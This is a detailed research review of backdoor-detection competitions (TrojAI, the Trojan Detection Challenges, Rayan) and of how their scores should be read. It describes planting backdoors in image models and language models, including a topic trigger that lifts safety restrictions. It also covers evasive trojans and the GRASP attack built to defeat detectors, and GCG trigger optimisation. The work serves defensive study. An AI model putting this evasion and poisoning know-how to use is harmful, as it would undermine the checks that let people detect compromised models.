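The reinforcement-learning rounds used agents, programs that learn by trial and error to earn a reward. In the game LavaWorld, the agent has to cross a grid to a green square without stepping into lava. To poison an agent, the evaluators reversed the reward whenever the trigger was present, so the agent learned to walk into the lava. The first LavaWorld triggers altered the numbers that represented the grid in the agent's input, so a real attacker would have had to tamper with the signal between a sensor and the model. In a later version, the trigger was a cross made of five lava squares, which could occur in the game without tampering.

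For the cyber rounds, the evaluators poisoned models that examine files or network traffic, mostly with clean-label attacks. In the PDF round, for example, they altered harmless documents, left them labelled as harmless and kept only alterations that could exist in a valid PDF. A model trained on these documents would learn to associate the trigger with harmless files.

The text rounds began with models for single tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive. In April 2024, the evaluators moved to large language models and fine-tuned them to give a fixed response to a fixed phrase. These backdoors turned out to be too easy to detect. One trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer", and the model would complete the phrase after seeing only the first word. For a round in October 2024, the evaluators trained models to answer the user's question properly and then drift into an advertisement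 for a made-up product. The trigger was still a fixed phrase, but the response was different each time.

A few rounds had faults. In the sentiment round of March 2021, some supposedly clean models were poisoned. The network-traffic models of February 2024 could learn from the addresses in the data instead of its content, so the evaluators randomised the addresses and ran another round the next month.

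The evaluators also list 28,235 models that they trained but did not use, compared with 19,264 in the official datasets. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2025), the catalogue entry for the unused models, explains that some were extras and others missed the required accuracy or attack success rate. The official rounds therefore favour accurate models with backdoors that work reliably, but a real attacker's backdoor might be less reliable and still do damage.

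### The scores

The first official measure was cross-entropy, which depends on both whether a detector is right and how confident it is. If the detector gives a model a probability p of being poisoned, the penalty is −ln p when the model is poisoned and −ln(1 − p) when it is clean. The score is the average penalty, so lower is better. A detector that always answers 0.5 scores 0.693, and the target in the early rounds was 0.345, about half that.

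Cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes heavily. For a clean model, an answer of 0.9 gives a cross-entropy of 2.3, 0.999 gives 6.9, and 1 gives infinity, so teams learned to keep their answers away from the extremes. In August 2020, one detector from Indiana University had a ROC-AUC of 0.71, clearly better than guessing, but a cross-entropy of 6.19, about nine times worse than guessing. A detector would get roughly that score if it were wrong about 30% of the models and gave the right answer a one-in-a-billion chance for each of them. The programme later made ROC-AUC its main measure.

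The table gives the best ROC-AUC in the research teams' main results for each approach. A dash means that those results include no score.

| Round | Hidden test models | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion and related methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, June 2020 | 100 | – | 0.91 |
| Images, August 2020 | 144 | – | 0.91 |
| Images, December 2020 | 288 | – | 0.92 |
| Images, February 2021 | 288 | – | 0.93 |
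| Sentiment, March 2021 | 504 | – | 0.95 |
| Sentiment, April 2021 | 480 | – | 0.94 |
| Named entities, May 2021 | 384 | – | 0.92 |
| Question answering, September 2021 | 360 | – | 0.92 |
| Three text tasks, January 2022 | 420 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Images, September 2022 | 216 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| PDF malware, December 2022 | 120 | 0.99 | – |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 185 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
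| LavaWorld, July 2023 | 238 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Question answering, August 2023 | 240 | 0.97 | – |
| Randomised LavaWorld, August 2023 | 296 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Android malware, November 2023 | 120 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | 48 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Language models, April 2024 | 12 | – | 1.00 |

These are the best results of many attempts, and some are less reliable than others. Several of the weight-analysis scores, including the 0.99 for images in September 2022, come from a linear classifier whose developers do not state whether they tested it on NIST's hidden models. The language-model score is based on 12 models. A detector that had a 90% chance of classifying each model correctly would get all 12 right 28% of the time.

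### Where each approach did best

Weight analysis did well on small models. ICSI's detector, which used simple statistics of each layer's weights, scored 0.99 on PDF malware, Android malware and LavaWorld, and took about ten minutes for the whole PDF round. ICSI found that, for a fixed dataset and trigger, detection got worse as models grew. The team suspects that a large model can spread a backdoor over many small weight changes, whereas a small one needs larger changes that stand out. ICSI also warns that larger models yield more features, so the detector needs more training models, and that different architectures are hard to compare.

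Detection was also easier when all the models in a round began as copies of the same pre-trained model, because a detector could subtract the original weights and examine only what had changed. This does not work when each model starts from its own random weights. The linear classifier scored 0.54 on one set of digit recognisers trained that way, and 0.87 after its developers sorted the weights. But on one architecture from TrojAI's September 2022 round, where the positions of the weights were informative, sorting reduced the score from 1.00 to 0.80.

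The two object-detection rounds give the clearest comparison of the two approaches. The linear classifier scored 0.96 in August 2022 but no more than 0.56 in February 2023, while Purdue University's trigger-inversion detector scored 0.96 and 0.93. The August round used two architectures and one dataset, and supplied 144 training models. The February round used three architectures and various datasets, but supplied only 121 training models. The linear classifier learns from these models, so in February it had fewer examples to learn from and more variety to handle, whereas Purdue's detector could examine each model separately.

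The evaluators selected detectors with a ROC-AUC of at least 0.85 and a cross-entropy below 0.5 for further study. Ten teams had at least one such detector in the August 2022 round, but only Purdue's team had one in the harder February 2023 round.

Trigger inversion is much slower. In the August round, a detector had ten minutes per model, but existing methods such as Neural Cleanse and ABS would have taken about 50 hours to try every combination of object, target class and box. Purdue's detector, ODSCAN, first runs a few steps on many boxes at once and continues only with the promising ones, which cut the time to a few hundred seconds.

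Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the competitive rounds, especially for larger models. Results from the January 2022 text round and the second object-detection round support this, but some of the best scores in their chapter on trigger inversion come from detectors that use other methods. SRI's detector for game-playing agents measures how each part of the agent's view affects its choices. For example, lava ahead makes a clean agent less likely to move forward, but may not have that effect on a poisoned one. SRI acknowledges that this method does not explicitly recover a trigger. In the language-model round, Purdue's winning detector, BAIT, searched for the response the attacker wanted from the model instead of the trigger.

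An attacker can also prepare for trigger inversion. Researchers at Indiana University, which took part in the programme, developed an attack called GRASP that changes how a model responds near its trigger. They report that it defeats detectors that search for the trigger by gradual adjustment. NIST's evaluators made later rounds harder, but the scores in the table do not measure how a detector would perform against an attacker who had studied it in order to evade it.

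### From one round to the next

The evaluators tested how specialised the detectors had become by running each one submitted to the image rounds of August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021 on the models from the other two rounds. All three rounds had the same basic task, but many detectors did much worse on models from the other rounds. ARM's team, for example, did well on the December models but poorly on those from August and February. Purdue's August detectors did well on the August models, transferred slightly to the December models and failed on the February ones.

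Purdue's later detectors were more general. Some of those submitted in February 2021 also did well on the August models and reasonably well on the December ones. SRI's February detectors did well in February but poorly on both earlier rounds. The evaluators count Purdue's result as a success for the programme, but by then Purdue had seen training models from all three rounds. Doing well on earlier rounds is easier than doing well on a later one, which is what a defender facing a new attacker has to do.

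The evaluators also compared scores on the training, test and holdout sets of the February 2021 round. Three early submissions from Purdue's team did very well on the training models but poorly on the hidden ones. The next submission did worse on the training models and better on the hidden ones, so the team had probably reduced the overfitting. In the examples they studied, the evaluators found no sign that teams did much better on the test set than on the holdout set, so apparently no one had learned the test set through repeated submissions.

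Two detectors transferred to new conditions. SRI trained its agent detector for LavaWorld and then applied it, without tuning, to the randomised version, where it scored 0.98. After BAIT won the April 2024 language-model round, the evaluators revised the round, and BAIT scored 1.00 again on its first attempt at the new version. Both detectors look for a consequence of the attacker's aim, such as an agent's indifference to lava or a fixed response. Such consequences may carry over better than statistical patterns in the weights, but in both cases the new models came from the same evaluators and had a closely related target behaviour.

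### Which poisoned models were hard to detect

Detectors' accuracy varies widely between models in the same round, which a single score does not show. In the September 2022 image round, the evaluators studied 96 detectors with an average ROC-AUC of 0.92. These detectors correctly classified 87% of the models with more than 15 classes, but only 76% of those with fewer. Their accuracy was also more than 20% lower on poisoned models whose triggers did not change the colour of the whole picture than on those whose triggers did.

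In the August 2022 object-detection round, training settings had an even larger effect. The evaluators studied 70 detectors there:

| Property of the model | Detectors right | Detectors right without the property |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for at least four epochs | 75% | 94% |
| Random colour and lighting changes in training | 79% | 95% |
| Trigger that changes an object's label | 67% | 89% |

An epoch is one pass through the training data. These are correlations, and the models differed in other ways. For instance, the models without a label-changing trigger include all the clean ones.

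The evaluators wanted to separate the influences of different model properties, so they trained a decision tree to imitate each detector. The tree used a model's properties to predict whether the detector would classify the model correctly. This let the evaluators calculate how much each property contributed to the tree's predictions. The trees matched the detectors with scores of 95% to 97%, which gave the evaluators confidence in the analysis. But they set no limit on the trees' depth and scored them on data that included their training examples. A deep tree can memorise those examples, so the high scores are weak evidence that the trees captured what makes a model hard to detect.

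The findings also conflict. Less accurate poisoned models were harder to detect in February 2021, but more accurate ones were harder in September 2022. The two object-detection rounds conflict in the same way, and the evaluators suggest this may be because they used accuracy on different datasets. They also contradict themselves about the February 2021 round. In discussing the results, they say that detection became harder as the trigger appeared in a larger share of the training data, but in their conclusion they list a smaller share as harder.

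One reason for such disagreements is that only a tiny fraction of the possible models could be tested. For February 2021, the evaluators estimate that the settings allowed about 900 million different models, of which they analysed around 300. They found fairly consistently that the architecture made little difference. There were exceptions, such as in September 2022, when one team's detectors correctly classified 95% of the models with one architecture and 67% of those with another.

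TrojAI's scores are averages over NIST's mixture of models. If a buyer's model has six classes and a faint local trigger, the relevant score could be much lower, and the data do not allow a good estimate of how much.

### Clean models that look poisoned

Models can learn natural trojans from shortcuts in ordinary data, for example by associating cows with grassy backgrounds. A detector that searches for small patterns that strongly affect a model's output will therefore find them in clean models too, and even a perfect test procedure cannot avoid this ambiguity.

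The evaluators tried to reduce false alarms by aiming for high accuracy when they built the models and making them as robust as they reasonably could against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool an ordinary model. This widened the gap between clean and poisoned models, but false alarms remained a problem. They would probably be more common among models built without such care.

Purdue built a second-stage check called Ex-Ray to filter out false alarms. Suppose a detector has found a pattern that makes a model label pictures of Alex as Brian. To find the smallest set of neurons that distinguishes ordinary pictures of the two, Ex-Ray swaps the activity of a few neurons between the pictures until the model swaps its answers as well. It then identifies the neurons that the suspected trigger affects. If the two sets overlap heavily, the pattern probably imitates Brian's real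 features, and Ex-Ray treats it as natural. Otherwise, it is more likely to be a planted trigger.

Purdue reports that adding Ex-Ray improved accuracy by 17% to 41% for ABS, 25% for Neural Cleanse and 2% to 15% for a detector from SRI, another team. However, an attacker could choose a trigger that resembles the target class, such as Brian's glasses, and hope that Ex-Ray classifies it as natural.

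The problem was harder with object detectors. Some patches changed the answers of clean models more than half the time, while the triggers ODSCAN reconstructed from poisoned models often worked only 50% to 70% of the time, because those models had learned to respond to an exact pattern. The success rate alone could not separate clean models from poisoned ones, so ODSCAN also used the model's confidence in each bounding box.

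Reese and colleagues suggest another way of combining detectors, in which weight analysis quickly screens a large collection of models and trigger inversion examines the ones it flags. This would save time and could give an investigator a specific trigger pattern to test, whereas weight analysis alone produces only a probability. A recovered trigger does not prove an attack, since a natural trojan can yield one too. But it identifies a weakness that an attacker could use, and the owner may want to fix it whatever its origin.

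### Weaker backdoors

Because the evaluators had left out models with unreliable backdoors, they ran separate tests on backdoors with a low attack success rate. Such a backdoor may be enough for an attacker who can try the trigger repeatedly and needs only one success. Reese and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that even a backdoor with a low success rate can make it much easier to get a language model to ignore its safety training.

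The weaker backdoors made little difference to detection in question-answering models. The median fall in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05, although some detectors may have had larger falls.

The results were different for language models. Four detectors had perfect scores on the models of the April 2024 round. On 12 weaker backdoors, their results varied widely, and the worst detector did little better than guessing. The four had looked equally good in the original round because its backdoors were too strong to reveal the differences between them. Twelve is again too few for precise estimates, but so large a drop is hard to explain by chance alone.

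Another experiment tested how clearly a backdoor shows up in a model's internal activity. The evaluators used a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on that activity. The mean best ROC-AUC was 0.998 or 0.865, depending on how they had placed the target in the training data. So the way an attacker builds the poisoned examples can affect how visible the backdoor is, even to someone who knows what to look for. The result is encouraging for research into how backdoors work. But the probe needed known triggers, which a defender with an unfamiliar model does not have, so its scores are not comparable with the sealed-test scores.

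### How well the evidence supports the programme's conclusions

Reese and colleagues describe large language models as a "security crisis" and say that they make traditional detection methods obsolete. Detectors did get perfect scores in April 2024, but the models in that test gave fixed responses to fixed phrases. The evaluators had also made them by fine-tuning existing models, which the evaluators acknowledge makes detection much easier. BAIT depended on the fixed response, while SRI's successful detector looked for phrases that the model had memorised unusually well.

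Other researchers have since planted backdoors without any fixed phrase, which leaves a detector no exact wording to recover. Reese and colleagues describe one that is triggered by a topic, such as computer science, and makes the model drop its safety restrictions. The October 2024 round came closer to testing this kind of backdoor by using varied advertisements, but the research teams' main tables of detection results contain no scores for it. The largest models in the programme had nine billion parameters, so it offers little direct evidence about the much larger ones that companies run. The warning is reasonable, but it rests more on what attackers could do than on detectors failing in the sealed tests, which mostly used easier backdoors.

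The programme's conclusion that nobody can yet remove a backdoor completely has stronger support. In the repair rounds, teams received a model and had to return a safer one. NIST scored the results by fidelity:

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × (performance after / performance before).

Performance means accuracy for an image classifier and the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, for a language model. Removing the backdoor entirely without reducing performance gives a score of 1. For clean models, NIST sets the first factor to 1, so only lost performance reduces the score.

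In a snapshot of the language-model leaderboard with entries up to December 2024, the best fidelity was 0.52, not much better than a team would get by returning every model unchanged. The leaderboard averages imply that 12 of the 21 test models were poisoned, so that team would get 1 for each of the nine clean models and 0 for the rest, for an average of 0.43. NIST's sample program scored 0.45. After the best team's repairs, the triggers still worked 66% of the time. Another entry reduced this to about 40%, but its models' MMLU scores fell to 25%, the score expected from guessing on a four-choice test.

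Repair worked much better for image classifiers. SRI's method corrects a model's internal activity as it processes each input. SRI reports a fidelity of 0.94 in one place and 0.97 in another. The method cut the attack success rate to 7%, with almost no loss of accuracy. But SRI had trained it on 288 traffic-sign models from an earlier round, half of them poisoned, and had used triggered images from them. A defender without a similar collection could not expect the same result.

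As well as AI red teams, the final report recommends combining model testing with checks on data sources, input filters and monitoring in use. The mixed detection scores are a good reason not to rely on a scanner alone. The evidence for red teams is less direct, because TrojAI compared detectors and never measured whether organisations with red teams caught more poisoning than those without. However, a red team could do something the sealed rounds did not. It could study the detector an organisation uses, build a backdoor to evade it, and test whether any of the other safeguards detect the backdoor.

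## Competitions to tell poisoned models from clean ones

TrojAI's research teams never saw the test models. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, a contest at the NeurIPS 2022 machine learning conference, the organisers published the test models without their labels, and each team uploaded a score for every model. This lets anyone with a decent computer take part, but it also lets people study the test models by hand and compare them with one another, which was impossible in TrojAI.

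The contest ran from July to November 2022, and the foundation Open Philanthropy funded its $50,000 in prizes. Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) report in *The Trojan Detection Challenge* that 193 teams joined and 70 submitted entries. A second edition in 2023 switched to language models.

### The models and the rules

The organisers trained 8,000 image classifiers. The detection track used 3,000 of them, split equally into a labelled training set, a validation set for practice and a test set for the final ranking. The classifiers were small convolutional networks for the MNIST digits, larger Wide Residual Networks for the photographs in CIFAR-10 and the 100-class CIFAR-100, and Vision Transformers for German traffic signs.

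Half of the networks had a backdoor. In half of those, the trigger was a patch of random black and white pixels, with a different size and position in each network. In the rest, it was a random pattern blended into the whole picture. Every trigger made its network give the same answer, whatever the picture showed.

Detectors already worked well against the ordinary versions of these attacks, so the organisers made them harder to find. They added the backdoors by fine-tuning clean networks, with a penalty for becoming too different from clean ones. They also trained each network to behave normally when given a wrong trigger.

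The official site of the Trojan Detection Challenge (2022) explains that the organisers had in mind an attacker who uploads a finished model to a sharing site such as Hugging Face and so has more control over the backdoor. A data poisoner has less control because the victim runs the training. In that respect, the contest was harder than a search for ordinary data poisoning.

In another respect, it may have been easier. The poisoned networks had gone through an extra round of training, and Mazeika and colleagues mention no matching round for the clean ones, so weight analysis may have picked up the extra training instead of the backdoor. Some networks keep a count of the training batches they have processed, which could reveal the extra training. The rules banned entrants from using this count and similar "loopholes", but entrants could still use anything they calculated from the trained weights.

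Such loopholes are easy to create by accident. The organisers of the Trojan Detection Challenge (2022) replaced their first dataset in July 2022 because a loophole affected the detection track's validation set.

### Four tracks

In the detection track, teams had to tell poisoned networks from clean ones. In two other tracks, they knew that every network was poisoned. For target-label prediction, they had to identify the class that the trigger produces, and for trigger synthesis, the position and shape of the patch. In the evasive-trojans track, teams built their own poisoned networks and tried to get them past a set of detectors. A final round tested detectors on networks made with one of the best evasive methods.

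The measure for trigger synthesis was intersection over union (IoU), the area where the predicted and true patches overlap divided by the total area they cover together. Two patches of equal size that share half their area have an IoU of one third.

| Track | Measure | First | Second | Third | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | ROC-AUC | Exness, 0.9998 | QCRI, 0.9996 | HRI, 0.995 | 0.737 |
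| Target label | Accuracy | HRI, 98.6% | PurdueRutgers, 96.2% | Exness, 95.5% | 55.7% |
| Trigger synthesis | IoU | HRI, 28.4% | PurdueRutgers, 28.1% | Exness, 11.1% | 6.6% |
| Evasive trojans | Highest detector ROC-AUC (lower is better) | Di Tang, 0.493 | NJUST, 0.526 | HRI, 0.542 | 0.739 |
| Final round | ROC-AUC | Di Tang, 1.000 | IUB, 1.000 | Exness, 0.997 | 0.603 |

The detection baselines were Neural Cleanse, ABS and MNTD. Neural Cleanse did best, but the winners were far ahead of it. Some of that gap comes from how the organisers built the test. They say on the Trojan Detection Challenge's *Tracks* page that they had checked that baseline detectors did much worse on their modified backdoors than on ordinary ones. They had also written their own version of Neural Cleanse and adapted ABS to the contest's networks. An organiser posting as mmazeika (2022) said in *Primary Round Concluded*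 that they planned to ask the original authors to check these versions but had not yet done so.

A team of three employees from Exness, an online trading company, won the detection track. They calculated simple statistics for each layer's weights, joined them into one list per network and trained simple regression models on the labelled networks. This approach did well on the digit and photograph networks, and ICSI's detector in TrojAI worked in much the same way. Like most of the winners, the team used different methods for different kinds of network. *What stands behind winning the Trojan Detection Challenge featured on the NeurIPS* (Exness, 2022) describes three separate solutions to the main task. The company also says that such attacks are still mostly theoretical.

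The test set had 500 poisoned and 500 clean networks, which makes 250,000 pairs of one poisoned and one clean network. A ROC-AUC of 0.9998 means the detector put about 50 of those pairs in the wrong order. A single clean network that scored above 50 poisoned ones could cause this, so the difference between first and second place is no evidence of which detector is better.

Teams found it much easier to work out what a backdoor does than what sets it off. HRI identified the target class 98.6% of the time, compared with about 6% for random guessing, averaged over the four datasets. For the triggers, its IoU (intersection over union) was only 28.4%, the score two patches of equal size would get if they shared about 44% of their area. HRI and Exness relied partly on trigger inversion, and PurdueRutgers combined two existing trigger-inversion methods. Mazeika and colleagues point out that a perfect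 IoU may not be a realistic goal, since planting one trigger can accidentally create others. Training the networks to ignore wrong triggers should have reduced this problem here.

### Why the organisers rewarded evasion

When the organisers designed the contest, detectors often scored above 0.90 on standard attacks, but Goldwasser and colleagues had just proved that some backdoors are undetectable in principle. The organisers wanted to know which result was the better guide to ordinary neural networks, and they could not have learned this from a contest with only familiar attacks. They also worried that future AI systems might hide their behaviour from the people overseeing them, and they saw backdoors as the closest thing they could already study.

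A contest like this could help attackers. Mazeika and colleagues respond that if serious undetectable attacks exist, defenders are better off knowing about them. They also restricted the evasive track to models that recognise digits, so nobody had to build a harmful model.

Each team received 200 clean networks and a list of 200 triggers with their target classes. It had to return 200 poisoned networks with an average attack success rate of at least 97%. The organisers' server ran three detectors on these networks: MNTD, one that used accuracy, and one that added random patterns to images and checked whether a network's predictions clustered in one class. A team's score was the highest ROC-AUC that any of the three detectors achieved.

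The server trained MNTD on the submitted networks, always holding some out for testing. Although its training data included many examples of the same attack it had to detect, MNTD did no better than guessing on the winning entries. This is a stronger result than evading a detector that was not trained on the attack.

The scores for the other two detectors are less reliable because teams could improve their position by pushing the detectors' ROC-AUC below 0.5, even though this made their networks easier to detect by reversing the scores. A detector with a ROC-AUC of 0.2, for example, ranks clean models above poisoned ones 80% of the time, so reversing its scores gives 0.8. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and say that the winning methods still beat the baseline attack after allowing for it.

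For the final round, the organisers used the method of NJUST, the runner-up, to make 1,000 new digit recognisers, half of them poisoned. The triggers and target classes came from the same distribution as before. This time the organisers gave teams no labelled examples and expected them to use their existing detectors unchanged. mmazeika (2022) explained in *Final Round Dataset* that the organisers wanted to see how well those detectors coped with a new way of planting backdoors.

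Among existing detectors, Neural Cleanse scored 0.603 and MNTD and ABS were at chance, but two teams ranked all 1,000 networks perfectly. One of them, IUB, ran a type of neural network designed for time series directly on the weights. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that a backdoor which evades existing detectors may still be easy for a new one to detect, and this result is good evidence for that.

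It is weaker evidence that defenders have an advantage over attackers. NJUST had built its networks to evade three known detectors, but not weight analysis. The contest ended before any attacker could study the winning detectors and respond. The networks were also small, and ICSI had found in TrojAI that backdoors are easier to spot in small models.

The rules also helped defenders by letting teams use statistics from the whole batch of test networks, for example to sort the networks into clusters. If half of 1,000 digit recognisers contain backdoors planted by the same method, clustering might separate them from the clean ones without any labels. Somebody checking a single downloaded model cannot do this. Mazeika and colleagues do not say whether the finalists used clustering.

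### The Rayan AI Contest

Detectors did much worse in a contest that gave them less help. Sharif University of Technology in Iran ran the Rayan AI Contest, and one of its three tasks was to detect backdoored models. *No Trust Issues Here* (Nafisi, Arvenaghi et al., 2025) describes the entry that came second in that task.

A detector received a model's weights and 1% of its clean training data, and had one minute on a single graphics card to classify the model as poisoned or clean. It had to do this without information about the type of attack. Some attacks used a different trigger for every picture, and some left the correct labels on poisoned training examples. The test models, which the organisers kept private, were trained on several image datasets. The winning team, AUTs, classified 79% of them correctly, Nafisi's team 78%, and the tenth-placed team 65%.

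Nafisi and colleagues started from an existing method called Mm-Bd, which was about 60% accurate on the task. Ordinary trigger inversion looks for a change to the picture. Their method instead changes the numbers that an early layer of the network passes on to the next one, and goes like this:

1. Put a batch of clean pictures through the first part of the network and record the layer's output.
2. Choose a class and adjust the recorded numbers over 100 steps, without changing the network's weights, so that the rest of the network becomes as confident as possible in that class.
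3. Score the class by the confidence reached, with a deduction if other classes respond strongly too.
4. Repeat for every class, and check whether the highest score is suspiciously far above the others.

A clean model should be about equally easy to push towards any class, while a backdoored one should be much easier to push towards its target class. In the last step, Nafisi and colleagues leave out the highest score and fit an exponential distribution to the rest. They call the model backdoored if, under that distribution, the probability of a score at least that high is below 0.08. In the simplest form of such a test, if the other scores average 2 and the highest is 6, the probability is e⁻³, or about 0.05, so the model is classed as backdoored.

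Nafisi and colleagues say the method works without prior information about the attack. But they chose the network layer and the distribution by trying every layer, and every distribution in a standard software library, and keeping the ones that worked best. To make that choice, they must have had some models they already knew to be clean or backdoored. The method also relies on one class standing out, so an attack with a different target for each class might get past it, as such attacks get past Neural Cleanse.

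Rayan's 79% accuracy can't be compared directly with the ROC-AUC of 0.9998 from the Trojan Detection Challenge. Unlike ROC-AUC, accuracy depends on where the detector draws the line between clean and poisoned, and on the share of poisoned models in the test. If 79% of the models were poisoned, a program that called every model poisoned would be 79% accurate, with a ROC-AUC of 0.5. Nafisi and colleagues do not give that share. Even if it was half, and the winner misclassified clean and poisoned models equally often, the winner's ROC-AUC could be anywhere between about 0.62 and 0.96.

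So we cannot tell from the two contests how much harder Rayan's task was. It is also unclear whether AUTs had a better detector than the runner-up. On a test of 100 models, for instance, a gap of one percentage point would be a difference of one model.

### What entrants know that a defender would not

The main advantage of a competition is that everyone tests their detectors on the same models. Researchers who run their own tests use different data, attacks and baselines, and many never publish their code, as Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025) complain in *DeBackdoor*. A ranking on common data is fairer and can show real progress over older methods on that data. The Trojan Detection Challenge also allowed only five submissions to the test set, which made it hard to win by trial and error.

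But entrants in that contest had 1,000 labelled networks to learn from. The organisers banned them from training more, because teams with more computing power would have had an unfair advantage. As a result, everyone learned from examples made by the people who had made the test.

In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) later measured how useful such examples are. They trained a linear classifier on nine-tenths of the contest's labelled networks and tested it on the rest. The same classifier had done well in several TrojAI rounds. With sorted weights, its ROC-AUC ranged from 0.87 for the digit networks to 1.0 for both sets of photographs. It generally needed about 50 labelled models to work well, but a company that downloads one model from a stranger has no labelled models to train on.

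Entrants also knew which attacks to expect. The organisers used variants of two well-known attacks because, according to the Trojan Detection Challenge's *FAQ*, they wanted a familiar starting point that they could then make harder. They left out language models because nobody had yet explored hard-to-detect backdoors for them.

How much this knowledge matters depends on how the test models differ from the training models. Huster and colleagues trained their detector on clothing classifiers with one kind of trigger and tested it on networks with another, and with sorted weights it still scored between 0.83 and 1.0. But they had built all of those networks themselves in the same way. In the TrojAI object-detection round of February 2023, the same detector performed close to chance, which they attributed to differences between the training and test models. A new trigger may therefore be less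 of a problem than models built by someone new, which a detector will always face with a real attacker.

DeBackdoor, the method of Popovic and colleagues, does without labelled models and does not even need the weights. It starts with a random trigger, makes small changes and keeps those that fool the model more often. Now and then it accepts a change for the worse, so that it does not get stuck. The attack success rate is a poor guide for this search because a slightly better trigger may not change any of the model's answers. Popovic and colleagues replace it with a smooth version,

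cASR = average over clean images x of 1 / (1 + e^(−λδ(x))),

where δ(x) is the model's confidence in the target class minus its highest confidence in any other class, after adding the trigger. A larger λ brings the result closer to the ordinary attack success rate.

Popovic and colleagues report a perfect ROC-AUC on networks from the Trojan Detection Challenge for every combination of dataset and attack except patches on digits, where it was 0.9. Some of those patches measured 10×10 pixels on a 28×28 picture, large enough to change one digit into another, so the search also found "triggers" in clean networks. Many of these turned other digits into an 8. The researchers also say they beat every entry in the contest, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.9, since the winner's overall score was 0.9998.

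A DeBackdoor user still has to know roughly what to look for, because the program searches only within a family of triggers the user chooses, such as patches or blended patterns. For WaNet, an attack that bends the picture slightly, Popovic and colleagues searched the range of settings given in the paper that introduced the attack. They flagged any model whose cASR exceeded 95%, which worked perfectly. For another attack, LIRA, their method again had a ROC-AUC of 1.0, but in one set of traffic-sign models the poisoned ones averaged a cASR of only 59%. The 95% threshold would have missed at least a third of them, so a user who does not know which attack to expect also does not know where to set the threshold.

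Entrants in the Trojan Detection Challenge knew that half of the networks were poisoned, about the same share as in TrojAI. Knowing the share helps entrants decide roughly where to split a ranked list and makes clustering the test models more promising, but it does not directly raise a detector's ROC-AUC.

An even split also leaves only 500 clean networks in the test set, too few to confirm the very low false positive rate a defender needs when poisoned models are rare.

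## Competitions to recover triggers and repair poisoned models

In the 2022 contest, a detector that picked up only a side effect of the poisoned networks' extra training could have scored as well as one that found the backdoors. Naming the trigger is stronger evidence of a backdoor because other people can test it by adding it to ordinary inputs and checking whether the model misbehaves. A trigger is also much harder to guess. When half the models are poisoned, guessing whether a model is poisoned succeeds half the time, but a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (the words and word fragments a language model reads) allows more than 10^22 five-token triggers.

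A developer who knows the trigger can search the training data for it, find out who supplied the examples that contain it, and block it in users' inputs. Recovering a suspected trigger can also show that a model was not poisoned. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model which forecasts spacecraft data may look poisoned because it has learned from an unusual manoeuvre. An engineer who sees the recovered pattern can judge whether it is harmless.

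Organisers can score a recovered trigger by comparing it with the planted one, as the 2022 trigger-synthesis track did with patches, or by giving it to the model and measuring its effect. The two scores can differ widely because a model may react the same way to many inputs that nobody planted. For image models, *DISTIL*, a paper on trigger inversion, warns that current methods cannot guarantee that the pattern they find is not just an adversarial perturbation, a change that fools the model without any backdoor.

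### A thousand triggers in one language model

The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge had two tracks, according to NeurIPS's *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)*. In one, teams looked for triggers in a language model. In the other, they tried to get a model to misbehave after its developers had trained it not to. Mazeika (2023) explained in *TDC 2023 Update* that the organisers had to judge the leading entries in the second track by hand. They could score the trigger track automatically because they knew which triggers they had planted.

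*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the trigger track from the entrants' side. The organisers had fine-tuned Pythia, an open-weight language model, to produce specific harmful texts in response to specific triggers. There were 100 target texts, each with ten triggers, so the model contained 1,000 backdoors. Teams received all 100 target texts and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80. They could work on a version with 1.4 billion parameters or one with 6.9 billion. An entrant's account, *My submission to the TDC Trojan Detection Challenge*, reports 26 entrants for the smaller model and 16 for the larger.

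The organisers used both kinds of score. They measured the match with the planted triggers using BLEU, a measure from machine translation that counts the words and short phrases two texts share. Suppose the planted trigger is "the old clock in the hall" and a team guesses "the old clock in my room". Four of the guess's six words appear in the trigger, as do three of its five pairs of consecutive words, two of its four triples and one of its three runs of four words. The BLEU score is the fourth root of 4/6 × 3/5 × 2/4 × 1/3, or about 0.51. BLEU also lowers the score of a guess that is shorter than the trigger.

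The recall for one target text is then

recall = average over planted triggers y of the highest BLEU(x, y) among the team's guesses x.

To measure the effect, the organisers gave each guess to the model, generated as many characters as the target text has, and used BLEU to compare the output with the target. They called this score the reverse-engineered attack success rate (REASR). A team's final score was the average of recall and REASR.

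Maloyan and colleagues give these results for the main methods:

| Method | Recall | REASR |
|---|---|---|
| Random sentences in the style of the known triggers | 0.14–0.17 | – |
| UAT (baseline) | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| GBDA (baseline) | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| PEZ (baseline) | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| ARCA | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, public code | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.167 | 0.987 |

The winning team could make the model produce almost any target text, but its strings resembled the planted triggers no more closely than random sentences did. Random sentences score above zero because short texts share some words by chance. The winner's two scores average 0.577, with over 85% of that coming from REASR. Most entrants had a REASR close to 1, so producing the target texts was easy, but recovering the planted triggers was left essentially unsolved.

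*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), a later account by an entrant, confirms that most recovered triggers did not match the planted ones. It also suggests that the gap between REASR and recall widens as models grow, but does not test this on larger models.

The winner's method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), begins with any string of tokens. For every position, it estimates which replacement tokens are most likely to bring the model closer to writing the target text. It tries a random selection of these replacements, keeps the best one and repeats the process with the new string. The table shows that the public version of GCG had almost no success, so the winner's success depended on more than the choice of method.

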